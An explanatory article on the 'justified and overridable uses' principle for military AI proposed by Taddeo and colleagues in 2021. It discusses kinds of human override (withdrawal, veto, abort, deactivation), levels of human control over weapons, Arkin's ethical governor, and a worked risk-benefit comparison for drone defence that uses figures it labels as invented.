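# Justified and overridable use of military AI: when it may be used, and whether humans can stop it

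## What does the principle say, and where does it come from?

"Justified and overridable uses" is the first of five ethical principles for military artificial intelligence (AI) that Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021) proposed as guidance for defence institutions in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*. It addresses whether the armed forces should have given a job to an AI system at all, and whether someone can stop the system if it goes wrong. On the first question, the principle requires whoever decides to use AI, or decides against it, to justify that decision. On the second, it requires that the decision to use AI stay reversible. Whether a person can halt a particular machine in the middle of an act is a separate question, which the paper discusses under another principle and leaves open for weapons.

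Mariarosaria Taddeo, who works on digital ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute, said in a later interview that who presses the button matters less than whether people can "unplug the systems in a timely and effective way" once they realise that a system is making a mistake (Taddeo and Sutcliffe, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, 2025). She added that staff need enough training to notice the mistake, and enough time and freedom to act on it.

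### The paper and its sponsor

The 2021 paper appeared in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard held posts at the Alan Turing Institute in London. David McNeish and Elizabeth Edgar worked for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Dstl also funded the work. One of its ethics fellowships supported Taddeo and Blanchard, and the underlying research was part of its autonomy programme. The paper ends with a note that it is ministry-sponsored research and should not be taken to represent the ministry's views or "any current or future UK MOD policy".

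The "justified and overridable" principle is a non-binding academic proposal, written partly inside a government laboratory. The UK Ministry of Defence published its own approach in June 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible*. *The UK's AI Principles* lists the ministry's five principles as human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. None of them is called "justified and overridable". *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) uses the ministry's list, rather than the 2021 list that included the earlier principle, as a worked example of a method for putting principles into practice.

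When they wrote, Taddeo and colleagues knew of only one set of AI principles that a defence institution had published for defence. It came from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, and they thought it too vague about control. The American principle of "governable" AI provides for deactivating a system that misbehaves, but they found no minimum acceptable level of control in it. They also found no protection for people's ability to "contest and override AI decisions". Their own five principles are as follows.

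1. Justified and overridable uses: an institution must justify using AI or declining to use it, and must be able to reverse either decision.
2. Just and transparent systems and processes: AI must not discriminate unduly or breach just war theory (the ethical tradition on when war and acts of war are permissible), and people must be able to trace how a mistake came about.
3. Human moral responsibility: only humans bear moral responsibility for what the systems do, either through the chain of command or as members of the network of people whose separate actions produced the harm.
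4. Meaningful human control: at the very least, a person must supervise the system, understand how it works and be able to "unplug" it in time.
5. Reliable AI systems: testing before deployment is not enough, and the institution must go on monitoring the system while it works.

The paper does demand something like a stop button, but under the principle of meaningful human control. Under the same principle, it rejects "fire and forget" uses, in which nobody keeps watch after the start. The two principles share a standard, since reversing a decision and unplugging a machine both have to be timely and effective. This may be why later readers so often treat them as one.

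### What the wording requires

Taddeo and colleagues state the core of the principle in two sentences. In the first, they require a justification for adopting AI and equally for not adopting it. Too little use creates opportunity costs, while overuse and misuse create risks. In the second, they add that either decision "should always be overridable, should it become clear that it leads to unwanted consequences".

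The part of the principle about not using AI is the more unusual. Sir Chris Deverell, a retired British general, complained in the Oxford Internet Institute's *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?* (2025) that people talk a lot about the risks of acting and much less about the risks of not acting. In one relevant case from the 2021 paper, a defence agency may have only a few minutes to decide whether a missile launch is a threat, tell its allies and choose a response. An AI system could combine satellite and sensor data in that time and reduce the uncertainty. Refusing such a system also has consequences, and under this principle a ministry has to give reasons for the refusal.

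The principle is not an argument for adopting AI either. The authors write that AI "is not a silver bullet". Drawing on earlier work by Luciano Floridi and colleagues on AI for social good, they say that often some other method works better, or the risks of using AI are unacceptable. They want an analysis of the ethical risks and benefits in the given context before anyone hands the task to AI.

An override, in the broadest sense, is any human act that stops or reverses what an AI system, or the decision to use one, has set in motion. The principle names one kind, withdrawal, in which the institution takes the task away from the AI. Read literally, the wording also covers a decision not to use AI. If a navy keeps AI out of its supply planning and spare parts keep arriving late, it must be able to revisit that decision.

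After a system enters service, the institution must constantly monitor whether the system's solutions remain ethically sound, and it must have procedures for reversing the decision to use AI. Taddeo and colleagues include both duties because AI systems learn and their outcomes are hard to predict. A use that was justified at first can stop being justified even if no one has made a mistake. The procedures must exist for every deployment, so a ministry could not rely on one general policy to cover each new system.

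The paper does not specify how quick "timely" is, who has the authority to reverse the decision, or what happens to the task afterwards. The last omission is serious because, as the paper warns elsewhere, defence staff could lose the skill to test software themselves if they leave the testing to AI. The institution would then keep the formal right to withdraw the system but have nobody to take over the work.

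### Consequences that nobody wants but the theory permits

A footnote to the principle addresses harm that is foreseen but not intended. Just war theory goes back to Cicero and Thomas Aquinas and supplies the basic principles of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. The theory's doctrine of double effect permits an attacker to strike a legitimate target even if the attacker foresees that civilians will be harmed, provided that the harm is a side effect and not the aim.

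Several rules limit that permission. Distinction allows attacks only on legitimate targets, such as combatants and military objects. Necessity allows only what military need requires. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Taddeo and colleagues cite necessity, proportionality and the care combatants owe to civilians, and conclude that the set of permitted unwanted consequences is "exceptionally limited".

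Without the footnote, the principle would be too strict, because every regretted civilian injury would be a reason to stop using the AI, even where just war theory would have allowed a human planner to cause the same injury. With the footnote, harm of that narrow kind does not count against the decision to use AI. Somebody still has to judge whether a given harm qualifies, which can be difficult outside physical combat. The authors concede that proportionality is hard to apply to a cyber operation, because it means weighing damage to data or services against a concrete military aim. They think just war theory can be extended to such cases, and call the task complex but "not impossible".

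### Three purposes, and the one left out

Taddeo and colleagues sort military AI by the purpose an institution uses it for. They prefer this to sorting by technical function because people can easily adapt software from one function to another, whereas a defence institution's purposes are clear and likely to last.

Sustainment and support covers back-office work, logistics and the protection of the military's own infrastructure. Examples include software that scans a network for anomalies and software that confirms a user's identity from mouse movements. Adversarial and non-kinetic use is directed at an opponent but applies no physical force. Its examples come from cyberspace and include systems that generate decoys for intruders and DeepLocker, an IBM prototype of malicious software that uses a neural network to select the target and disguise the program until it reaches the target. Adversarial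 and kinetic use brings AI into combat. It ranges from ATLAS, a system for the US Army that helps soldiers identify threats and ranks potential targets, to weapons that find and attack targets with no human input.

Military uses of AI must meet more ethical requirements the closer they are to combat. A cyber operation needs meaningful control and measures against escalation, as well as everything required of a logistics tool, such as transparency and respect for human autonomy. Deverell describes the scheme as a ladder on which the impact of a mistake grows with each step. He sees little sense in denying the armed forces a logistics application that civilian firms may use.

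The five principles cover support and non-kinetic uses. They exclude kinetic uses, which the authors reserved for a second stage of their research, though they did survey the ethical problems of such uses. The authors count helping to identify targets as kinetic use, so the principles don't cover autonomous weapons or even programs that only recommend targets to an officer.

Anyone who cites "justified and overridable" as a rule for strike drones or targeting software is therefore extending it. The extension has some merit, because if the demands only grow towards combat, a missile presumably needs any safeguard that a cyber operation needs. But a missile in flight differs from a logistics program in ways that directly affect whether its use can be reversed, and the 2021 paper contains no argument about these differences. Taddeo later discussed lethal weapons at length in the book *The Ethics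 of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). According to a review of the same title in Modern Diplomacy (2026), she keeps the three purposes and insists that AI used for intelligence analysis must remain overridable.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Much of the later argument depends on who makes the decision. A decision-support system gives information or recommendations to a human, who decides. An autonomous weapon system, as the term is usually used, can identify, select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) treats the two together because both affect the human role in decisions about force, though armed forces use them in different phases of targeting.

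Three phrases describe the human's role in a system's actions. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each action, as when an officer confirms every shot from an air-defence gun. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead unless a person intervenes, so the gun fires unless the officer cancels. With the human out of the loop, nobody has a part in what the system does once it is running, as when the officer switches the gun on and leaves. Under meaningful human control, Taddeo and colleagues require at least a human on the loop.

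Governments define autonomous weapons differently, and they disagree on whether a weapon that humans can stop counts as one. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from states and international organisations. China's 2018 definition lists "impossibility for termination" among the basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. The Dutch definition of 2017 describes a weapon that humans deploy knowing they cannot stop an attack once it has begun. Under either definition, a weapon that someone can call back would not count as autonomous. The US definition of 2012 expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. No treaty settles the matter, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in November 2026 states failed to agree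 even on a mandate to negotiate one.

Taddeo and Blanchard agree with the American approach on this point. They argue that autonomy makes human intervention unnecessary but does not make human control impossible, so a definition should distinguish the two. They define an autonomous weapon system as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal in a changing environment, without the direct intervention of another agent. Its purpose is to exert physical force against an object or a person, and it can "identify, select or attack the target" unaided. People may be in, on or out of the loop while it operates. The word "or" makes this definition broader than those of the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which require a weapon to both select and attack targets.

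The definition excludes a landmine, which pursues no goal and only reacts to a footstep, but it can include a gun that follows fixed rules to shoot down incoming objects. This distinction depends on how much one reads into a machine's "internal states", and it seems weak because the gun also reacts to a trigger.

The definition also says that such a weapon may be able to learn, by changing the rules by which it moves from one state to the next. Taddeo and Blanchard included this optional feature because only the French and Chinese definitions mentioned learning, although armed forces were replacing rule-based systems with adaptive ones. Adaptation is a main source of unpredictable behaviour. It also complicates the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. A reviewer has to foresee a weapon's effects, largely by testing it, but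 a weapon that keeps learning in the field may no longer behave as it did in testing.

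## What exactly can a human override?

Writers on military AI use "override" for at least four ways of stopping a system that no longer behaves as it did in testing. These ways differ in who acts and how much time that person has. An armed force prepared for one may be unable to carry out the others.

| Act | Who acts | When | On what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The institution or commander who chose to use AI | After a review, which may take days or months | The decision to give the task to AI |
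| Veto | The operator or officer who receives the system's output | Before the action starts, sometimes with seconds to spare | One recommendation or planned action |
| Abort | The operator or commander who supervises the action | After the action starts and before it takes full effect | One action under way, such as an attack |
| Deactivation | Anyone with access to the switch and the authority to use it | At any time while the system runs | The whole system, or its connection to the task |

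An air base might use AI to defend itself against drones. Suppose the software detects a small aircraft and recommends shooting it down, but the duty officer recognises a civilian survey drone and refuses. The veto saves the drone but doesn't correct the way the software identifies hostile drones, so the same recommendation will probably come back with the next survey flight. If the officer recognises the drone only after an interceptor missile has been launched, it is too late for a veto and only an abort can help. An abort works only if the missile can still receive and carry out a command, and the missile could still cause damage where it comes down.

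Deactivation stops all the software's proposals, right and wrong, and leaves the base with no defence until people take over the job. A missile already in flight may carry on if it steers itself. The decision to use AI also still stands, so the next shift can switch the system on again. To reverse that decision, the air force must withdraw AI from the job and give the work back to human radar operators, if it still has any. Withdrawal is the slowest of the four, and the system may keep shooting during the review unless someone also switches it off.

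### Where the 2021 paper puts each of them

In their first principle, "justified and overridable uses", Taddeo and colleagues discuss withdrawal but not individual outputs. They discuss a veto elsewhere, when they criticise the US Defense Innovation Board's principles for leaving out human autonomy. They argue that autonomy protects people's ability to dissent from a decision based on AI, so defence staff should be able to override such decisions when they are mistaken or inappropriate. However, they did not make autonomy one of their own five principles. Anyone who reads the 2021 paper as demanding a veto can therefore cite this criticism, but not the definition of "justified and overridable uses".

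The fourth principle, meaningful human control, covers deactivation and "timely intervention". "Intervention" is broad enough to include aborting an attack, but the paper doesn't work through such a case because combat is outside its scope.

Taddeo and colleagues describe a minimal and a maximal version of this control. In the minimal version, a human on the loop understands the system and can "unplug" it in time. In the maximal version, the people in charge combine technical, legal and ethical training, so that their decision to let the system work takes all of these into account and is more than "a mere vetting of the system". This training gives them no further power to stop the system, so the difference between the versions lies in how much people know when they decide to let it run.

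The authors allow the amount of control to vary with the situation, but they want a minimum, because control below some level is too slight to matter. They also tie control to a rigorous assessment of what might go wrong. If an institution cannot provide that assessment even where control is low, they consider the use of AI ethically unwarranted.

### From withdrawing a system to overruling it

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (January 2025) is a white paper from the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the German applied research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. It summarises "justified and overridable uses" as a demand that AI systems serve a legitimate military objective, comply with international humanitarian law and remain under human oversight and control. This summary leaves out the principle's duties to justify a refusal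 to use AI and to be able to reverse the decision.

The white paper then combines the principle with meaningful human control and the American idea of "governable" AI. The resulting principle, governability, requires that a user be able to override an AI-based decision at any point or deactivate the system completely. The person overriding is now an operator, whereas in the 2021 paper an institution reviewed its own choice.

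The change makes sense because the white paper is about the design of assistance software, and nobody can build a ministry's review procedure into a user interface. But a ministry that equated the two principles could believe it had satisfied the older one as soon as the screen had a "reject" button. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB also acknowledge that the 2021 principles leave out combat, but in one of their scenarios an AI assistant reports that a hostile convoy has become a valid target, which the operator then approves.

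In their first scenario, a submarine on a surveillance mission scans the surface with an optronic mast, an electronic periscope. One neural network finds man-made objects in the image and another sorts them into types of vessel. Two of the three vessels in view are civilian, and the third is unclear. To show that the scenario is technically realistic, the developers ran a photograph of a whaling ship through a classifier of this kind. It gave its highest score, 28%, to "training ship", a class they call "rather civilian", followed by 20% for "patrol boat", a military class.

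The software warns the officer that it cannot decide, and the screen shows that one kind of mistake would harm the submarine and the other would harm civilians. The officer clicks a button to analyse the image, and the software logs the click. Two heatmaps then show which parts of the image raised each score. The method behind them, called RISE, hides random parts of an image and records how the score changes, so it needs no access to the network's inner workings. The ship's rigging had raised the "training ship" score, and an object at the bow had raised the "patrol boat" score. The officer zooms in, recognises the object as a whaling harpoon and concludes that this is a fishing boat. Since the boat is close and heading towards the submarine, the officer orders a dive to avoid a collision.

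Nobody overrides an AI decision in this story. The software had not chosen a label, so it prompted the officer for help, and the officer supplied the missing fact. The white paper discusses an override only in a hypothetical it adds afterwards, in which the system settles on "military" because that score is slightly higher, the officer cannot reject the label, and the submarine might take countermeasures against a whaler. But the civilian label had the higher published score, so the system would have chosen that one.

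Both labels were wrong. The developers trained the classifier on the twenty most common classes in a database of fighting ships, and they concede that it does not seem to recognize whaling boats. The warning appeared because no class scored high enough for a confident classification. An unfamiliar vessel that strongly resembled a patrol boat could have produced a confident wrong answer and no warning. The officer would then have the least reason to use a veto, even though it would matter most in that case.

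The scenario illustrates what an officer would need to make a well-informed veto, which is a warning, a reason for the machine's uncertainty and time to take a second look. It gives no evidence on how often officers would get the answer right, because the developers chose the photograph for the purpose, the interface is a schematic drawing, and no officer tried it out.

A veto also depends on how the software connects to the systems and procedures around it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that designers have to build in human authority, because having a person somewhere in the chain does not secure it. Staff must be able to reject an output without breaking the workflow, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. Unclear or high-stakes cases should go automatically to a higher level of review, and no output may trigger the use of force by itself. That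 last condition is the most important for a veto, because it means that no force is used if the officer does nothing.

### Approving an action and vetoing one

A person who must approve each action and a person who may veto it can both say no. But if the person doesn't answer, perhaps because they are overloaded or the radio link is broken, a system that requires approval holds its fire, while one that acts unless vetoed shoots.

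*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces two of the jobs now given to the "human in the loop" to different fields. The job of preventing unintended harm comes from aviation, and the job of authorising consequential actions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. A veto can serve to prevent unintended harm, but it is a poor way to authorise an action, since someone who merely failed to object in time has not clearly authorised anything.

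In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, distinguishes five levels of human control over weapons. He based the scale on research into how people supervise machines.

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them.
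3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

He fully accepts only the first level. He would accept the second if the person has the time and attention to judge each target properly, but he worries that a ranked list would tempt people to take whatever is at the top. He rejects the other three, including the third, the classic human in the loop, where the person's only task is to confirm the computer's choice. He argues that people in this role tend to accept the choice without looking for evidence against it, which is known as automation bias.

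At the fourth level, time pressure makes this worse. The attack also goes ahead unless someone intervenes, which Sharkey thinks undermines the presumptions in humanitarian law that protect civilians. This objection would hold even if the operator were perfectly alert.

Even at the first level, Sharkey requires a way to quickly suspend or abort the attack as well as deliberation beforehand, because people deliberating before an attack cannot account for a school bus that turns into the street afterwards. An ordinary artillery shell would fail this standard because it cannot be stopped once fired.

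Later writers kept Sharkey's scale but changed what it measures. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call their version only slightly modified. At its fourth level, a program selects and engages targets under the supervision of a human who can override its choices and abort the attack. Sharkey's operator at this level has a limited time to refuse an attack before it starts, whereas theirs has no stated time limit and can also halt an attack in progress. A government's promise of "level 4 control" would therefore mean different things depending on which paper's definition it used. HCSS (2025), a paper from a think tank in The Hague, also makes the abort central. It describes autonomous weapons whose attacks humans can interrupt or neutralise, and would in principle prohibit fully autonomous weapons that do not maintain human control.

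How useful an override is depends on how long the operator has to use it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares two hypothetical weapons. Humans help set up the task for both, and each weapon then selects the specific target itself. After that, nobody can override Weapon A, while an operator can override Weapon B but has very little time to do so. Formally, A has a human out of the loop and B has a human on the loop, but the two will behave in the same way if B's operator has too little time to understand the situation.

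Firlej and Taeihagh consider a harder case, in which Weapon B faces an enemy's autonomous weapon. B begins to attack things outside its original selection, so the operator has reason to stop it, but the enemy's weapon will not stop. The operator then has to weigh the harm B may do against the danger of leaving its task undone. They conclude that operators need guidelines on when to use this form of control, which they call a "finger on the button". They contrast it with control by design, the testing and legal review that people carry out before a weapon is in use. Their idea of a manual override also includes the operator taking control of the system. This leaves less of the task undone than switching the system off, provided that the operator can do the job by hand.

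### Overrides that permit force

All the overrides so far restrain a machine, but an override can also make a machine fire when its own rules forbid it. The most detailed design for this comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2006 Arkin proposed a project on robot ethics to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM. One result was an "ethical governor", a program that decides whether an armed robot may shoot.

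Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, explain how people could overrule the governor, which checks every proposed shot against two sets of constraints. Forbidding constraints come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot. Obligating constraints come from the rules of engagement for the particular mission and state when the robot must use force. The robot may fire only if no forbidding constraint applies and at least one obligating constraint does. The governor records the result in a variable called "permission to fire", and the operator's override reverses its value.

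| Governor's setting | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The robot can fire, against the governor's setting |
| Fire | No | The robot fires |
| Fire | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

One of their scenarios re-enacts a 2006 incident in which Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The fighters are legitimate targets and the robot has suitable weapons, but the laws of war protect the site, so the governor withholds permission. A commander who wanted to attack anyway would need the override in the second row of the table.

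Arkin and colleagues took their reason for including that row from the just war philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that people may override the laws of war only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", and that whoever does so must bear the guilt. They would never leave that choice to a machine, but they thought a human commander might need it, so they added safeguards. The screen shows each constraint that the shot would violate, with an explanation, and the operator must tick them off one by one. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must then authorise the override with separate codes, neither of which may originate on the robot's own platform. The system immediately reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities, partly in the hope of making people think twice.

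Stopping the robot is much easier. One person can do it immediately from the console, without reading an explanation. Arkin described this to Communications of the ACM as "a big red button". It makes sense for stopping the robot to be easier than permitting it to fire, because a mistaken permission could lead to an atrocity, while a mistaken stop usually means a missed target. Arkin and colleagues do not recommend the permissive override in general, and suggest it may be wise to leave it out so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". But soldiers could be hurt or killed if the robot fails to fire while defending them from attack, a role that the design allows.

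The logic in the table has a weakness that the safeguards do not obviously remove. It is an "exclusive or", which means that the robot can fire when exactly one of the two inputs says yes:

final permission = governor's permission XOR operator's override

If the governor permits a shot and the operator presses stop, both inputs are "yes" and the robot holds its fire. Suppose a civilian then walks into view and the governor's setting changes to "do not fire". If the operator's override is still in place, exactly one input is "yes", so the robot can fire even though the operator pressed stop and the governor forbids the shot. To prevent this, the software would have to clear the override every time the governor's setting changed. A safer rule would let the robot fire only if the governor permits it and nobody has pressed stop. That rule removes the second row of the table, so a stop can never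 turn into a permission.

The design remained a prototype. In the feasibility experiment, a member of the research team played an inexperienced user and checked whether the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions before a mission. The team did not test either kind of override in the experiment. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers get little or no feedback after they hand in such a project, and that he did not know whether the Department of Defense would use the system.

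A later paper, *Taming the Killer Robot* (Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, 2022), uses "override" in yet another sense, to mean setting aside a civilian rule rather than stopping a machine. It proposes eleven principles for military AI as an alternative to a ban on autonomous weapons. The word appears only in the claim that armed forces sometimes need permission to set aside limits that bind companies and politicians, for example on operations abroad.

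Their principles do provide for control, but they word it differently and demand less. One calls for a system of human control and accountability that doesn't necessarily put a human in or on the loop when the weapon uses lethal force, which is less than the minimal version in the 2021 paper requires. Another requires only that people have "an indirect, asynchronous influence" on the weapon's decisions. Austin Wyatt, who wrote the principles with two others, has since argued in work with different colleagues that meaningful human control is inadequate in military settings. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing it with meaningful human command.

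The last of the eleven principles, that military AI be "malfunction-ready", comes closest to covering deactivation. Its suggested remedies include remote or manual shutdown, automatic shutdown when the system detects a fault, and a built-in way to cut off the fire control unit from the rest of the platform. These all deal with malfunctions. If a weapon works as its makers intended but selects a target that its commander considers wrong, the principle does not clearly give the commander a veto.

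Galliott and colleagues also favour a design, called MinAI for "minimally just AI", in which the machine can overrule the human. Such a weapon could cancel an attack a person had ordered if it detected surrendering soldiers, diplomats or a protected symbol such as the red cross in the target area. An enemy could exploit this by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. The commander would then want the permissive override that Arkin hesitated to include, but the article gives no procedure for that case.

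## How is the use of a military AI system justified, and who decides?

In "justified and overridable uses", "justified" refers to making a good decision in the first place, whereas an override can only correct a decision already made. The 2021 paper requires an analysis of risks and benefits but gives no procedure for it. Taddeo and colleagues worked out part of one in 2024. The two papers' requirements can be arranged into five steps, in the order they would be carried out.

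1. Name the task and the alternatives, including doing it without AI.
2. List the benefits and risks of each alternative, and the people who would bear them.
3. If there is an adversary, apply necessity, distinction and proportionality. These are limits, so an option that targets civilians is out, whatever its benefits.
4. Write down beforehand what would change the answer.
5. Monitor the system, and repeat the assessment when one of those things happens.

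A ministry that starts from a product on offer may ask only whether the product is acceptable and overlook alternatives, such as hiring two more clerks. Benefits are also hard to establish, because a benefit is the difference between what happens with AI and what would have happened without it, and only one of these can be observed. Deverell, the retired general, complained on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people in this debate often present opinions as facts although nobody can check the counterfactual. A ministry can partly estimate the benefit by running the software alongside its staff for some months, with nobody acting on the output, and comparing the software's results with the staff's.

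### Supply software and cyber operations

Suppose an army is considering software that forecasts how many truck parts each depot will need. There is no adversary, so the just war limits hardly matter. The army can weigh the benefits and harms using figures it already records, such as late deliveries and unused stock. Staff can check each forecast against what the depots actually needed, and the army can usually repair the damage from a month of bad forecasts. The remaining risks, such as staff forgetting how to forecast by hand, are much like those in a private company.

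Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, contrast software for ordering uniforms with AI in weapons or in nuclear retaliation. They want requirements to be stricter when harm is more likely or would be more severe. By that standard, some logistics software should be assessed more strictly than the software for uniforms, because dividing blood or ammunition among units under fire can lead to deaths.

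Suppose the army wants software that breaks into an enemy's air-defence network and chooses which machines to disable. Necessity requires the army to ask whether jamming the radar for an hour would be enough. Distinction between military and civilian targets is difficult if the network also serves a hospital. Proportionality is hard to apply because lost data and military advantage can't be measured in the same unit. The harm may also be delayed, since deleting patient records may hurt nobody that day but many people over the following year.

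Lawyers disagree on when the proportionality rule applies. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points to a dispute among the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. They disagreed on whether an operation that stops a system from working but causes no physical damage counts as an "attack". If it doesn't, the legal ban on disproportionate attacks may not cover it, and the limit would have to come from the ethical assessment.

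Identifying everyone who bears the risk is also hard. The malware NotPetya, which the United States attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread in 2017 from Ukrainian tax software and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. An assessor who considered only the Ukrainian targets would have misjudged who would be harmed and how much.

In her book, Taddeo rejects simple analogies between cyber operations and physical warfare, according to Modern Diplomacy. She proposes separate principles for cyber conflict, meant to discourage attacks that make cyberspace less stable. This adds instability to the list of harms, since an operation can increase it without breaking anything.

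### A worked comparison

The air base from the previous section illustrates how much of an assessment can be quantified. Its defence against drones is a use of force, so the 2021 principles do not strictly cover it. All the figures below are invented.

Over a month, the radar follows 100 hostile drones and 2,000 harmless objects, mostly birds and light aircraft. An officer needs 40 seconds to check an object. One in five objects of each kind appears so close that it reaches or passes the base before the officer can finish the check. Every interceptor the base fires in time hits its target. The air force is considering three options.

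- **No AI.** Officers check every object. They have enough time for 80 of the drones and recognise 90% of them, which is 72. They also have enough time for 1,600 harmless objects and wrongly shoot at 1% of them, which is 16.
- **AI advises.** A classifier flags 95% of the drones and 2% of the harmless objects, and officers check only what it flags. Among the flagged objects that leave them enough time are 76 drones and 32 harmless objects. The officers wrongly dismiss 2 of the drones and wrongly approve shots at 8 of the harmless objects.
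- **AI acts.** The classifier fires at everything it flags within a second. It hits 95 drones and 40 harmless objects.

| Result over a month (invented) | No AI | AI advises | AI acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile drones that get through | 28 | 26 | 5 |
| Harmless objects shot down | 16 | 8 | 40 |
| Officers' checking time | 23 h 20 min | 1 h 30 min | None |

The adviser does better than unaided officers on every row and saves them almost 22 hours. But this result depends on the officers rejecting 24 of the 32 false alarms they have time to check. If they grew used to agreeing with the software and approved more than half of these 32, the base would shoot down more harmless objects than it did without AI.

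The choice between an adviser and a system that acts is harder. Letting the classifier fire stops 21 more drones and destroys 32 more harmless objects. Let *d* be the harm done by a drone that gets through and *w* the harm done by a wrong shot. On these figures, letting the software act does less harm in total only if

21 × *d* > 32 × *w*, or *w* < 0.66 × *d*

So a wrong shot would have to be less than about two-thirds as bad as a drone getting through. The radar data cannot show whether it is. If the harmless objects are nearly all gulls, *w* is small. But if there is a flying club nearby, one wrong shot could kill two people, while many of the drones might only damage a runway. Using the system also shifts risk from soldiers on the base to people flying past it, and adding up the harms does not show whether that is fair.

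Unaided officers make 44 errors and the classifier alone makes 45, so a supplier could truthfully report 97.9% accuracy for both, even though 28 drones get through in one case and 5 in the other. Proportionality and distinction also apply to each attack, so a low error rate over the month does not show that it was reasonable to fire at a particular aircraft.

A fourth option is to let the software act only on objects that appear too late for an officer to check. It would fire at 19 late drones and 8 late harmless objects, and officers would handle the rest as before. Seven drones would get through, and the base would shoot down 16 harmless objects, as many as with no AI. Compared with the adviser, this option stops 19 more drones but shoots down 8 more harmless objects. Someone still has to judge whether those extra wrong shots are acceptable, but the trade-off is much better than the one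 above, and an air force that considered only the other three options would have missed it.

Before switching the system on, the air force should write down what would make it reconsider the decision to use it. Reasons would include a new flying club, an enemy drone built to look like a bird on radar, or a test in which officers approved more than half of the false alarms.

### From error rates to lethal weapons

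On the podcast, Deverell imagined a weapon with a 99% chance of correctly identifying and locating a target, a 99% chance of selecting the right weapon to use against it, and a 99% chance of hitting it in a way that complies with the law of armed conflict. If each figure holds once the earlier steps have succeeded, all three steps would succeed about 97% of the time (0.99³), and about three attacks in a hundred would go wrong. He asked why armed forces should not use such a weapon, since by his definition it would be better than humans, and he wanted them to work out quickly how much confidence is enough for each kind of use.

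With the last of his three figures, he treats proportionality as something a weapon achieves at a known rate. To measure that rate, people would first have to judge many strikes one by one and agree on which were proportionate. They would also have to measure how well humans do at the same task to show that 97% is better.

The last chapter of Taddeo's book, "Just War Theory and the Permissibility of Autonomous Weapons Systems", extends the assessment to combat. According to Modern Diplomacy, she holds that such weapons must meet the principles of necessity, distinction and proportionality, and describes deep disagreement over whether they can. Letting machines make life-and-death decisions also raises doubts about legitimacy that better technology would not remove. She uses the term "moral gambit" for accepting responsibility in advance for an autonomous weapon's unpredictable effects. She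 concludes that this is permissible for non-lethal weapons but impermissible for lethal ones, where it gambles with human lives.

The air base does not clearly fall on either side of that line, because the intended targets have no crew, but some of the 40 harmless objects might.

It is also unclear whether owning such weapons would make a state go to war more readily. Deverell thinks people overlook the possibility that AI deters war, as nuclear weapons seem to have done. Taddeo replied that her research had found no way to tell how autonomous weapons would affect the proportionality of going to war. If she is right, an honest assessment by the ministry would have to say that this effect is unknown.

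### Turning the principle into requirements

In their 2024 paper, Taddeo and colleagues propose that a board independent of the defence institution should interpret ethical principles. They fear that a ministry would otherwise choose the interpretation that suits it, or leave the hard choices to employees who lack the expertise and resources to make them. The board would include specialists in AI, military ethics and law, along with representatives of the armed forces, technology suppliers, civil society and organisations such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. It would follow the discourse ethics of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which people argue until they find a rule whose consequences everyone affected could accept as fair.

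The board would work in three steps.

**Abstraction.** The board divides a system's life into stages: procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. For each stage, it records what could go wrong and who is accountable. In the paper's sample model, the defence institution alone is accountable for procurement, operation and retirement, and it shares accountability for design, development and evaluation with the supplier.

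The board interprets a principle by asking what it is meant to protect, much as a constitutional court does with a broad clause, and uses the answer to set requirements for each stage of a project. For "justified and overridable uses", the paper suggests three requirements that a project might have to meet before moving from procurement to design. The first is an analysis of the ethical risks of using the system for a specified goal, with a plan for reducing them. The second is a cost-benefit analysis showing that the system has military or organisational value and that any infringement of rights is proportionate. The third is a description of how humans will be able to override the system.

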